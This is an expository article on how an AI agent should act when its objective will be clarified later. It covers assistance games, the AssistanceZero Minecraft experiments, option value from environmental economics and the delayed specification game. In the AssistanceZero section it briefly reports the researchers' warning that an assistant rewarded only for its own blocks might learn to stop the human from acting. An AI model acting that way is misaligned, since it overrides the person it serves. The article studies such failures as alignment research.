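# Progressive goal specification: how an AI agent should act when its objective will be clarified later

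## What does it mean to specify an AI system's goal progressively?

In progressive goal specification, an AI system starts a task knowing only part of what someone wants, and receives the rest, or changes to it, while it works. Economists and lawyers call the person who hands over a task the principal and the one who carries it out the agent. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies both terms to AI systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. The objective is what the principal wants. In Kolt's example, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The user has not said whether any platform will do, which ways of making money are off limits, or how often the agent should ask for consent.

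In progressive goal specification, an AI agent starts with an incomplete objective and has to act on it because it would lose too much by waiting for the complete one. The agent can also expect clarification, meaning information about the objective that arrives after it has started, whether or not it asked. Without that expectation, the problem would be ordinary decision-making under uncertainty, in which the agent can only choose the best action given what it already knows. Because it expects to learn more, the agent also has to consider how its early actions will affect its ability to pursue the fuller objective later.

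Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, illustrate this with an Uber driver who has no passenger. The driver does not know the next destination but can head for a spot near many likely customers. Similarly, the staff of an empty restaurant cannot cook the first order until someone places it, but they can prepare for common orders.

"Progressive goal specification" is a descriptive phrase rather than an established term, and researchers use several related terms with somewhat different meanings. Turner and colleagues use the term "delayed specification". Their model is a variant of the assistance game, in which a human and an agent share one reward function that only the human knows. In their variant, the human discloses the whole objective at a single later moment, and the agent cannot learn anything about it before then. In *RepoMAS*,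 Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe "progressively specified tasks", where the opening request omits some requirements for success and the agent discovers them from documents, tools or its own failed attempts, without anyone having to state them. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) study conversations with large language models and use the term "evolving intent", because the user's wishes may themselves change during the conversation.

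### Reveal, revision and switch

Tack and colleagues describe what a user wants at any moment as a task plus a set of details, only some of which the user has mentioned. A reveal supplies a missing detail, as when someone who asked for a good restaurant in New York adds that they are vegan. The user's goal is the same as before, but the agent now knows more about it. A revision changes a detail the user has already stated, such as the location from New York to Brooklyn, and the agent must discard the old value. A switch changes the task itself, such as from finding a restaurant to booking a table, while details like the location carry over. A single message can combine all three.

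After a reveal, everything the agent was told earlier still holds, though some of its guesses may turn out wrong. A revision invalidates part of what the agent was told, so it may have to discard work based on that part.

In practice the two can be hard to tell apart. The user who moves the search to Brooklyn may have changed their mind, or may have meant Brooklyn from the start and spoken loosely. In the second case the objective never changed, and the agent has only corrected bad evidence about it. Tack and colleagues treat every revision as a real change of intent. Turner and colleagues' model allows only for a reveal, so their results do not automatically extend to people who change their minds.

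### Why objectives start out incomplete

Some objectives are incomplete because the instructions were careless, but much depends on what else the agent knows. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified when its wording and the available context together do not settle which actions the user intends. For example, "Delete the old logs" may be clear enough only to an agent that has read the company's retention policy. An agent that picks one reading of an underspecified request and acts on it is assuming what the user intends.

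Even a careful principal will leave gaps in the objective it gives an AI agent. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) call the misspecification of AI objectives "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", drawing on what economists and lawyers know about contracts. Nobody writes a complete contract, which would specify the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten. People who draft contracts cannot think of everything, trying to do so is expensive, and they cannot describe some of what they care about in terms a court could check. Designers of AI systems similarly overlook side effects and economise on engineering, and they don't know how to teach a machine some goals.

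In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Dylan Hadfield-Menell made the point about unforeseen cases more strongly. Specifying a system means, in principle, deciding the right action for every observation it could receive. People cannot consider all of these, and they might have to experience some situations before they could judge them.

Song and colleagues listed 1,551 separate requirements for 270 tasks in coding, mathematics and answering questions from documents. The opening requests stated 360 of them, less than a quarter. A system could infer another 474 from the request or from standard knowledge of the field. The remaining 717 typically emerged only during the work. Song and colleagues assembled these tasks to study missing requirements, so the proportions are a poor guide to requests in general.

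Sometimes the principal doesn't have the missing information either. Hadfield-Menell described to Filan a model called the assistive multi-armed bandit, in which a person learns their own preferences by trying things. Someone from a society without tea or coffee has to taste both to learn which they prefer, and a helper would be wrong to treat their first choice as a settled preference. Working out what one wants also takes time and mental effort, so a principal may reasonably stop long before reaching a full answer.

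A principal may even leave the gap on purpose. The economist Patrick Bolton describes a model he built with Antoine Faure-Grimaud in which the parties to a contract don't spend time on contingencies they can sensibly leave for later, and may give one side the right to decide when the time comes. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see an AI designer as facing the same choice between working out a fuller objective now and leaving part of it until more is known. The risk in leaving part of it is that the system is already acting on an objective that the designer might have improved by delaying deployment.

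### Employment and incomplete contracts

The idea of paying for the right to decide later goes back at least to Simon (1951). *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* contrasts a sales contract, under which the worker sells a task that both sides have defined in advance, with an employment contract, under which the worker lets the employer choose the task afterwards. As CORE Econ's textbook unit *The firm* summarizes the argument, an employer who can easily specify the task can hire someone for that task alone, but one who does not yet know what will need doing has reason to take on an employee.

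Simon also asked how far the employer's authority should reach. Aghion and Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority*, quote his answer that a worker accepts authority only over a limited set of tasks, the worker's "area of acceptance". A bookkeeper might agree to work on any of the firm's accounts but refuse to clean the windows.

Economists have since questioned how much this explains. *Employee or Contractor?* (Raith, 2023) describes two long-standing objections. The first is that workers in most modern societies cannot sign away the right to choose their own actions, so a theory of employment has to explain why they obey. The second is that authority may not help a firm adapt, since the firm could buy each task on the market when it needed it. In Raith's own model, contractors adapt just as well as employees. Either kind of IT specialist will work on the database rather than the website if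 that is what the firm needs today. But the contractor can decline or ask for more money, whereas the employee has promised to be available at an agreed wage.

Raith's correction improves the analogy with AI. A principal who starts an agent on an unfinished objective needs it to accept later instructions without renegotiating. Raith's employee obeys because the job is worth keeping, but an AI agent isn't paid, so its readiness to accept new instructions has to come from how its developers built it.

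Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the theory of incomplete contracts to AI. In their example, a robot that has learned to carry boxes across an empty room meets a vase in its path. Its reward depends only on boxes, so it ignores the vase. A human mover whose contract also mentioned only boxes would walk around it, because law and custom add implied terms to her contract and she knows she could lose money, future work or her reputation if she broke the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need a comparable way to consult norms outside their stated objective. They doubt that a blanket rule against disturbing things could replace this, since the boxes might hold equipment for trauma patients, in which case the vase wouldn't matter.

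Kolt points out that this analysis predates the current way of building AI agents. Language models train on enormous amounts of human writing, and a good one needs no special clause about vases, so the example is somewhat less persuasive now. But an agent cannot work out from general norms whether a particular team still wants a particular folder. It must get that information from somebody or act without it.

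Contract theory explains why a principal would start an agent on an unfinished objective, but it gives less guidance on how the agent should act. The employee in Simon's model can wait for the boss to choose a task, while an AI agent halfway through a job often has to act before its objective is clarified. How to choose well in that situation is a problem for decision theory.

### A running example and its vocabulary

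Suppose a manager tells an AI agent to free space on a shared drive. The drive holds files from an old project. The manager has not mentioned them, and the agent is 95% sure they are unwanted.

A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, including which files are on the drive, which are in an archive and which no longer exist. An action is something the agent can do in a state, and it leads to a new state that sometimes depends partly on chance. A policy is a rule that specifies which action to take in every situation the agent may meet. For example, the action "archive the files" could be part of the policy "archive the files, then delete them if the manager confirms that nobody needs them".

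A reward function represents the objective by assigning higher numbers to states or outcomes that the principal likes better. The agent on the shared drive has two candidate reward functions and does not know which is the manager's. Losing the project files is harmless under one and a serious harm under the other.

Discounting means counting later rewards for less than earlier ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step later and as 8.1 if two steps later. The closer the factor is to 1, the more weight the agent gives to rewards after clarification.

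The agent's belief over objectives is the set of probabilities it assigns to what the principal may want, such as 95% that the files are unwanted and 5% that somebody wants them. Bayesian updating is the standard rule for changing a belief in response to evidence. The agent multiplies the probability of each possibility by how likely the evidence would be if that possibility were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose the access log shows that a colleague opened one of the files yesterday, and that such an entry is ten times as likely if somebody wants the files. The probability that they are unwanted falls from 95% to about 66%, because the odds fall from 19:1 to 1.9:1. If the agent gives a possibility zero probability at the start, no evidence can raise it.

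The example also needs payoffs. The numbers below are invented, and they describe the choice before the agent has looked at any log.

| Action | Files unwanted (95%) | Files wanted (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Delete now | 10 | −50 |
| Archive | 6, plus 3 if the agent deletes them later | 6 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Deleting frees the most space, but the agent cannot undo it, so the loss is large if somebody wanted the files. Archiving frees less space but keeps the files safe, so it is worth 6 whether or not anybody wants them. If the manager later confirms that the files are unwanted, the agent can gain 3 more by deleting them from the archive, for a total of 9, one less than deleting them at once.

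The example involves a reveal because the files are wanted or unwanted from the start, and the agent finds out later. If the manager first approved the deletion and then asked for the files back for an audit, that would be a revision. If the manager dropped the storage problem and asked the agent to hand the old project over to another team, that would be a switch, and an agent that had already deleted the files would have nothing to hand over.

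## How can a hidden goal that is clarified later be modelled?

The standard model of a hidden goal is the assistance game, in which a human and an agent share a reward function that only the human knows. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) formally defined this game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

The assistance game started from inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a reward function from someone's behaviour. A robot that watches a person every morning can infer that she wants coffee. It should then bring her some, but a robot that copied her reward function would try to get coffee for itself. These methods also assume that the person does the task efficiently, as if she were alone. If she wanted the robot to take over, she would do better to explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is, and the robot might ask what a button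 on the machine does. The assistance game allows this teaching and asking by treating the person and the robot as partners in one task.

### The elements of the game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the game as the tuple ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩. The example of the manager and the agent on the shared drive can illustrate each element.

| Symbol | Meaning | On the shared drive |
|---|---|---|
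| S | The possible states of the world | Which files are on the drive, in the archive or gone |
| Aᴴ, Aᴿ | The actions open to the human and to the agent | The manager can open a file or send a message; the agent can archive or delete |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | A deleted file never comes back |
| Θ | The possible values of θ, a hidden parameter that encodes the objective | "Files unwanted" and "files wanted" |
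| R | The shared reward, which depends on the state, both actions and θ | The payoffs for deleting, archiving and doing nothing |
| P₀ | The probabilities of each starting state and each θ | 95% unwanted, 5% wanted |
| γ | The discount factor | How much space freed next week counts today |

A starting state and a value of θ are first drawn from P₀. Only the human sees θ, but both the human and the agent know P₀. At every step, both see the current state, each chooses an action, and each then sees the other's action. The agent's policy may depend on all the states and actions so far, but not on the rewards, which could reveal θ.

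The human knows θ from the start, and θ never changes. The model therefore covers cases where a fixed goal is revealed later, but not cases where the human revises the goal or is still working out what they want. Clarification can come at any step, through anything the human does, whereas in the delayed specification game of Turner and colleagues it all comes at one moment.

Both players earn the same reward, so the human has a reason to teach the robot even though the rules don't require it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with a human and a robot who make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human moves first and makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

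Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so if she were alone she would make two staples. But the robot would then infer that she prefers staples and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. This lowers the value of her own move by 0.02 but raises the value of the robot's by 4.1. In the optimal solution she makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55, whereas someone who ignored the robot would do so only at exactly 0.5.

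### The agent's side as a single-player problem

In a Markov decision process, the agent sees the whole state, and the next state depends only on the current one and the agent's action. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), part of the state is hidden and the agent has to infer it from observations. The DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah explained on the podcast TalkRL how an assistance game turns into a POMDP.

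Suppose the agent knows the human's policy, π_H(aᴴ | s, θ), which is the probability that she takes action aᴴ in state s if her objective is θ. She then no longer counts as a second player. From the agent's side her moves are chance events, like the weather, except that their probabilities depend on θ. The full state is the pair (s, θ), of which the agent sees only s, and her actions are observations that carry information about the rest. After each one, the agent updates its belief b by Bayes' rule:

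b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) × π_H(aᴴ | s, θ)

The symbol ∝ stands for the final rescaling. The access-log example relied on such an assumption about how colleagues behave. Once the agent has its belief, it can choose the right action from that belief and the current state, without the history that led to them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a related result for the case where the human's policy can also be chosen. They imagined a coordinator who picks both the human's and the agent's policies before the human learns θ. The coordinator's problem is also a POMDP, with a hidden state space of only |S| × |Θ| elements. The assistance game is exponentially easier than general problems in which two cooperating players each hold private information, because θ is the only private information in it. They conceded, however, that nobody can program a human to follow her half of the plan.

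### Assistance compared with reward learning

Shah and his colleagues argued in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) that an agent should learn and act under a single policy. The alternative, which they call reward learning, uses two modules. One estimates what the human wants, and the other acts to maximise expected reward under that estimate. The estimate can be a full probability distribution, so it may preserve the uncertainty. But the acting module cannot ask questions, and the learning module does not take into account what the acting module will do.

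In the kitchen example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, but it doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, and it can't reach her at the office. All three pies have the same crust, so an assistance policy can make the crust now, ask Alice which filling she wants when she comes home, and then add it. Reward learning cannot express this plan because it puts asking in one module and baking in another. The robot must either wait for Alice's answer before making the crust or bake a whole pie on a guess, which will be wrong two times out of three if the fillings are equally likely.

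The same difference appears in the shared drive example, between two agents that hold the same belief about the files. One expects no further information. It values deleting now at 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7 and archiving at 6, so it deletes. The other expects the manager to settle the matter later, which raises the value of archiving to 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 6 = 8.85, so it archives.

An assistance policy can also limit its questions to what matters for the task. A household robot that tries to learn its owner's whole reward function might ask when she likes to have dinner, what colour she would paint the house, and where she would hide if Martians invaded. All the answers would tell it something about her objective, but a robot that takes its own likely plans into account can postpone the last question until there is some sign of an invasion.

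The agent can also learn about the goal from what the human does in passing. Shah describes a robot that starts with the dirty dishes, which obviously need doing. While it works, it sees its owner collecting ingredients for a pie, so it fetches the mixing bowl and the egg beater. A reward learner could pick up the same information, but it would have to watch her finish baking and could only help the next time.

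People often suggested to Shah that a reward learner could alternate between learning and acting, ten steps at a time. He and his colleagues concluded that this fails because the learning and acting modules still don't communicate. While acting, the robot would plan as if its current estimate of the reward were final.

These arguments concern ideal agents. As Shah says, the paper compares theoretically optimal policies and doesn't address how to obtain them. It also concerns how a system behaves rather than how developers train it. Shah thinks training on human feedback could produce either kind of system.

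### Why exact solutions are intractable

An ideal assistance policy needs a plan for every belief the agent could come to hold. Shah explains that this is difficult because the agent must keep a probability for every possible reward function and update all of them each time the human acts. The work grows quickly as the agent plans further ahead. If the human has 20 possible actions at each step, there are about ten trillion possible sequences over ten steps, and each may leave the agent with a different belief.

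A common shortcut is to assume that the agent will learn θ immediately after its next action. The agent can then calculate the value of that action under each possible objective and average the results, weighted by its belief. The helper in *MindZero* (2026) scores its actions by a weighted average of this kind. On the shared drive, the shortcut leads to the right choice because the value of archiving is again 8.85. But under this assumption the agent has no reason to ask a question if asking has any disadvantage, because it expects to learn the answer without asking.

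### AssistanceZero

Earlier studies had solved assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with about 10⁴⁰⁰. In it, a human and an AI assistant build a house together in a simplified version of the computer game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions with ten types of block. Only the human can see the plan of the house. The two share a score, which rises by one point for each block that either of them correctly places or removes and falls by one point for each mistake. Some useful work, such as digging out the foundation, requires little knowledge of the plan, while adding the final decorations requires a lot.

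Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning method that adjusts a policy based on the rewards it collects. The resulting assistant built almost nothing. They think the reward was too noisy, because it also depended on the human's moves and because a sensible guess about the plan could still be wrong. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were mistakes, so it learned not to build. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but they warn that an assistant trained this way might learn to stop the human from acting so that it could do the work itself.

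Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman level at Go and chess by simulating possible continuations of the game. That kind of search needs to know the reward for each move and what happens next, and in an assistance game both depend on θ. A neural network therefore reads the history of play and produces four outputs:

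- which actions look promising
- how much reward to expect from here on
- how likely each type of block is at each position in the finished house
- what the human will probably do next

In each simulation, the search picks a promising action, draws a human response from the predictions, averages the reward over the predicted goals, and continues from the resulting state. After many simulations, it chooses an action. The network then trains on the finished games to match the search's choices, the rewards, the human's moves and the true plan. The network's prediction of the goal serves as the agent's belief over objectives. Because it predicts each position in the house separately, it needs about 11,000 numbers instead of one for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses.

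Laidlaw and colleagues also trained two assistants the way companies train language models. The first, the pretrained assistant, learned to predict a builder's next move from 10,000 simulated games. The second was a copy of the first, fine-tuned to imitate recordings of an expert human assistant. The table gives the results with simulated humans on houses that did not appear in training. Its two halves use different simulated humans, so the figures are comparable only within each half.

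| Simulated human | Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitation only | Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation only | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitation and planning | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation and planning | Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
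| Imitation and planning | Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Imitation and planning | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

They then tested the assistants with real people. Each participant built the same house five times, first for practice and then alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in random order. On a five-point scale, participants rated the helpfulness of the fine-tuned assistant 1.7 on average, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. Participants also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were most impressed by how AssistanceZero handled corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the participant broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

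The comparison with imitation is less decisive than the gap suggests, because the expert had assisted in only nine recorded games, which is very little to imitate. Laidlaw and colleagues also left out reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual next step in training a chatbot, because people would struggle to rate single moves such as a step to the left. Placing a wrong block in Minecraft loses one point and the block is easy to remove, so the experiment is weak evidence about tasks with irreversible actions.

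They propose extending the method to language models by treating chat messages as the actions and a description of the user's task as θ. One model would play the user and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, but it would have learned about users only from a model imitating one.

### Dependence on the model of the human

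Everything the agent infers about θ depends on π_H, so a wrong model of the human can make the agent confident of the wrong objective. This is the main objection to assistance games. Combining learning with acting does not answer it, because an assistance game, like reward learning, still needs a model of how the human's actions relate to her reward (Milli, 2022, *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*).

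Behaviour alone cannot separate the human's habits from her objective, which limits the obvious remedy of learning both together. A manager who never opens the old project files may not want them, or may want them and have forgotten where they are. Shah tried learning both at once and described the result on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP (2020). The learned habits and the learned reward reproduced the behaviour when combined, but the reward on its own was close to arbitrary, and an agent that optimised it earned about zero on average. He had to supply extra information to do better.

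In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022), the assistant keeps a belief over both the person's biases and her reward, so it can help someone whose biases the designers did not know in advance. But its starting belief has to favour some combinations of bias and reward over others, or it will run into the ambiguity that Shah found.

Laidlaw and colleagues built their model of the human from data and checked it against real people. They recorded five people over 18 games and compared eight models. The two models based on the assumption that people maximise reward built too fast, completing at least 99% of a house in ten minutes, while the real people completed 80%. The best model that imitated the recordings completed only 41%, apparently because its small errors accumulated. Adding planning to that model raised this to 75%, and an assistant trained with the combined model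 also worked well with the other simulated humans.

That is a good answer for one narrow activity, but people in general are harder to model, as Shah explained on TalkRL. Researchers can't put a person through a million training games, people differ from one another, and each person changes as she learns.

Researchers also disagree about whether the agent should assume that the human is trying to teach it. The office-supplies example suggests that it should, since an experienced user would choose informative actions. But Milli proves that, in any game where both players share a reward, assuming that the human simply pursues her objective is more robust than assuming that she is teaching. Milli's experiments with human data support this.

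Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend the teaching assumption with a small building task. A human and a robot take turns placing blocks to make either an L or one other Tetris shape, and only the human knows which. Once two blocks are stacked, she can put the next one on top or at the side. Both moves are equally good if she wants the L, but only the side works if she wants the other shape.

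A robot that assumes she isn't teaching considers a side placement twice as likely if she wants the other shape. If the robot gave that shape a probability of b beforehand, the placement raises that probability to at most 2b/(1 + b). A robot that starts at 25% ends at 40% and still completes the L. If it starts below one third, nothing she does on that turn can stop it from completing the L. A robot that assumes she is teaching reasons that she would have signalled an L by building upwards, so a side placement must mean the other shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in a certain class of games this reasoning identifies the goal in one step and solves the whole game optimally, without the intractable planning. They argue that it makes the robot more responsive to the human whether or not she is teaching.

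But someone who wants the L and isn't trying to teach the robot would put the block at the side about half the time, and the robot would then conclude that she wanted the other shape. The teaching assumption gives more control to people who know how the robot will interpret them, but it can mislead the robot about people who don't.

A person and an assistant who work together repeatedly could learn to understand each other. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient algorithms for this case. In each of T rounds, the human sees something about the world that the assistant can learn only from her actions. Regret is how far the pair's total reward falls short of about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best joint policy would have earned. It grows no faster than roughly T^(3/4), so the average regret per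 round shrinks towards zero. If the two share a string of random numbers, the rate improves to roughly T^(1/2), close to the best possible. These guarantees require the human to follow a learning algorithm too, so they don't cover people who behave as they please.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* avoids the problem by not inferring the objective. Its agent instead tries to increase how much the human's actions influence what happens. The agent does not need a theory of what her behaviour reveals about her wishes, but it also does not use good evidence about them, such as the evidence that makes the manager's agent 95% sure that nobody wants the files.

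## What should the agent do while it waits to learn the goal?

While it waits to learn the goal, an agent should keep doing useful work, but it should put off an irreversible action unless the gain from acting now exceeds the value of being able to choose later. In the 1970s, economists worked out how to calculate that value, mostly for decisions about land.

### Option value in economics

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published the central result in 1974, and Claude Henry published a similar one the same year. Suppose a government can build on a forest now, build on it later, or leave it alone. Building is permanent, and the government will later know more about the forest's value. If it only compares the average benefits of building and preserving, it will build too readily, because it overlooks that it can still build later if it preserves the forest now.

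Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a version with two periods. B₁(0) is the benefit of preserving the forest in the first period, and B₁(1) is the benefit of building. The benefits in the second period, B₂(0, θ) and B₂(1, θ), also depend on θ, which stands for whatever the government does not yet know. Building now settles both periods and is worth B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)], where E means the probability-weighted average. The value of preserving the forest for now depends on whether the government learns θ before it decides again:

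- if it does, B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]
- if it does not, B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

A government that learns θ can pick the better option in each case, while an uninformed one must pick one option for all cases. The informed government could always make that same choice, so learning never lowers the value of preserving. The option value is the amount by which learning raises it. Economists often call this quasi-option value, to distinguish it from an older concept that depends on how much people dislike risk. Fisher's version applies even to someone who doesn't mind risk.

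Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied how people choose between menus, which are sets of options from which they will later pick one. Someone who prefers flexibility considers a menu at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it. She may also strictly prefer two menus combined to either one alone, whereas if she were sure of her tastes, she would be just as happy with whichever menu held her favourite option. Kreps proved that such choices make sense if she is uncertain about her future tastes and values a menu by the best option on it under each taste she might have.

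Archiving the old project files on the shared drive leaves the option to keep or delete them later, while deleting them now removes that choice. The agent is uncertain about the manager's wishes rather than its own, but the calculation is the same, even if the manager has not yet made up her mind.

### Option value on the shared drive

Let q be the probability that the files are unwanted. Deleting them now is worth 10q − 50(1 − q), or 60q − 50. If the agent expects no clarification, archiving is worth 6, so deleting is better if q exceeds 56/60. If the agent expects the manager to clarify later, archiving is worth 9q + 6(1 − q), or 6 + 3q, so deleting is better only if q exceeds 56/57.

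| | No clarification expected | Clarification expected |
|---|---|---|
| Value of deleting now, at 95% confidence | 7 | 7 |
| Value of archiving, at 95% confidence | 6 | 8.85 |
| Confidence needed to justify deleting | 93.3% | 98.2% |

Expecting clarification lowers the risk the agent can accept that somebody wants the files from 6.7% to 1.8%.

The option value of archiving is 8.85 − 6, or 2.85. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) describes it as a shadow tax on the irreversible action. An agent that forgot about the coming clarification would value deleting at 7 and archiving at 6. Subtracting 2.85 from the value of deleting leaves 4.15, so the agent would correctly choose to archive. An agent that already values archiving at 8.85 doesn't need the tax, and applying it would count the same benefit twice.

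Irreversible actions can still be worth taking despite the tax. Fisher and Hanemann quote Arrow and Fisher's remark that irreversibility only reduces an action's benefits, which the decision-maker then weighs against the costs as usual. When the agent is 99% confident, deleting is worth 9.4 and archiving 8.97, so it should delete even though it could find out for certain by waiting.

The agent gains only 1.85 from the prospect of clarification, less than the option value of 2.85, because without that prospect it would have deleted the files for an expected 7. Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, call this gain the waiting value and show that it never exceeds the option value. The difference has caused some confusion. Fisher argued that his option value was equivalent to the one Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck defined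 for business investments, which is the gain from being able to postpone. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* cites later work by Christian Traeger showing that the two are related but distinct.

Clarification may also never come. Attanasi and Montesano account for this by assigning a probability to information arriving in time. If the manager replies with probability c, archiving is worth 6 + 2.85c, which exceeds 7, the value of deleting, once c is above about 35%. An agent whose manager rarely answers messages should therefore delete at 95% confidence.

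### When waiting is the wrong choice

The argument for waiting assumes that information arrives whatever the agent does. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning and contrast it with cases in which only the irreversible action provides the information. An oil company, for example, may have to drill off the California coast to find out whether oil is there. The need to drill for information strengthens the case for some drilling, though not necessarily for developing the whole field. Attanasi and Montesano add that the scale of the action often matters, since felling a few trees reveals little about whether a species will die out. On the shared drive, nobody may notice the old files until they disappear. The agent could then hide one folder for a week and see whether anyone complains. It would learn as much as it would by deleting the folder, and it could easily undo the change.

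Waiting can also have irreversible effects. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where delay avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. If the shared drive is about to fill up and stop a payroll run, doing nothing no longer keeps the manager's options open, but archiving might.

Option value also doesn't make up for poor estimates of everything else. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues (2002), who found that uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary values right, such as the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. Such estimates matter in the file example too. If losing wanted files is a loss of 10 rather than 50, deleting is worth 9 and archiving is still worth 8.85, so the agent should delete even though its goal will be clarified later.

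When the agent chooses how much to commit, rather than whether to act at all, expecting to learn more later does not always favour caution. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) reviews this question. Arrow, Fisher and Henry had covered all-or-nothing choices and benefits proportional to the amount committed. In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein considered a firm that buys machines before it knows the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. Expecting to learn the price can lead the firm to buy fewer machines or more, depending partly on how easily workers can replace machines.

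Narain and colleagues still think the effect holds widely. They define it as a move towards the first choice that leaves the most freedom later, which need not be the smallest purchase, and they consider the remaining exceptions unusual. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) describes an experiment on people's portfolio and investment decisions. It found strong support for Henry's result that people who expect more information take a less irreversible position today.

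An agent can also put off one irreversible action without putting off the whole task. The agent in *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) starts on plans that may have large effects, and pauses to get more information about the reward when its next action would destroy option value. A general penalty on impact would discourage it from starting such plans. On the shared drive, the agent could list the old files, add up their sizes and prepare the deletion, then stop before carrying it out.

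### The delayed specification game

Fisher's model has one decision before the information arrives, but an AI agent may act hundreds of times before it learns the goal. The delayed specification game covers this longer wait. Turner and colleagues write it as the tuple ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴬ}, T, s₀, γ, ⟨Θ, R_θ, D⟩⟩. Most of the symbols mean the same as in the assistance game. Aᴬ contains the agent's actions, s₀ is the starting state, and D is the agent's belief over objectives.

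The rules are simpler than in an ordinary assistance game. There are finitely many states, and the reward depends only on the state. The human's actions affect only what the agent knows. At a random time t, she announces the whole reward function, which assigns a number to every state. The agent knows the probability distribution of t but cannot influence it.

Once the human announces the objective, the agent should follow an optimal policy for it. The remaining problem is to choose the prefix policy, which is how the agent behaves until the announcement.

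To find the best prefix policy, Turner and colleagues split the agent's total reward at the moment of the announcement. Suppose the true objective is R and the human announces it at step t. The agent's total discounted reward is then

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + … + γᵗ⁻¹R(sₜ₋₁) + γᵗV*(sₜ)

V*(s), the optimal value of state s, is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it starts in s, knows R, and acts as well as possible. It depends on the objective.

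The agent doesn't know R, so it has to average this sum over D. Before step t its moves cannot depend on R, because it has no information about R. Each reward R(sᵢ) therefore becomes E[R(sᵢ)], the average reward of that state across the possible objectives. From step t on, the agent's moves do depend on R. It has to work out the optimal value under each objective separately and only then take the average, E[V*(sₜ)]. The value of a prefix policy is therefore

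Σᵢ₌₀ᵗ⁻¹ γⁱ E[R(sᵢ)] + γᵗ E[V*(sₜ)]

averaged over the times at which the human might speak and the states the agent might reach. Before the announcement the agent needs a single plan for all objectives, like the government that has to choose without learning θ. Afterwards it can choose the best plan for each objective, like the informed government.

Turner and colleagues state their theorem in terms of POWER, a measure of how well an agent in a given state could achieve a range of objectives:

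POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

The definition leaves out the reward of the current state, because the agent is already there and can't change it. The factor in front converts a total over all future steps into an average per step. Substituting POWER into the sum and multiplying everything by 1 − γ gives the main theorem. The value of a prefix policy is

(1 − γ) Σᵢ₌₀ᵗ γⁱ E[R(sᵢ)] + γᵗ⁺¹ POWER(sₜ)

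again averaged over times and states. A good prefix policy thus balances the average reward it collects before the announcement against the agent's ability to pursue the true objective afterwards.

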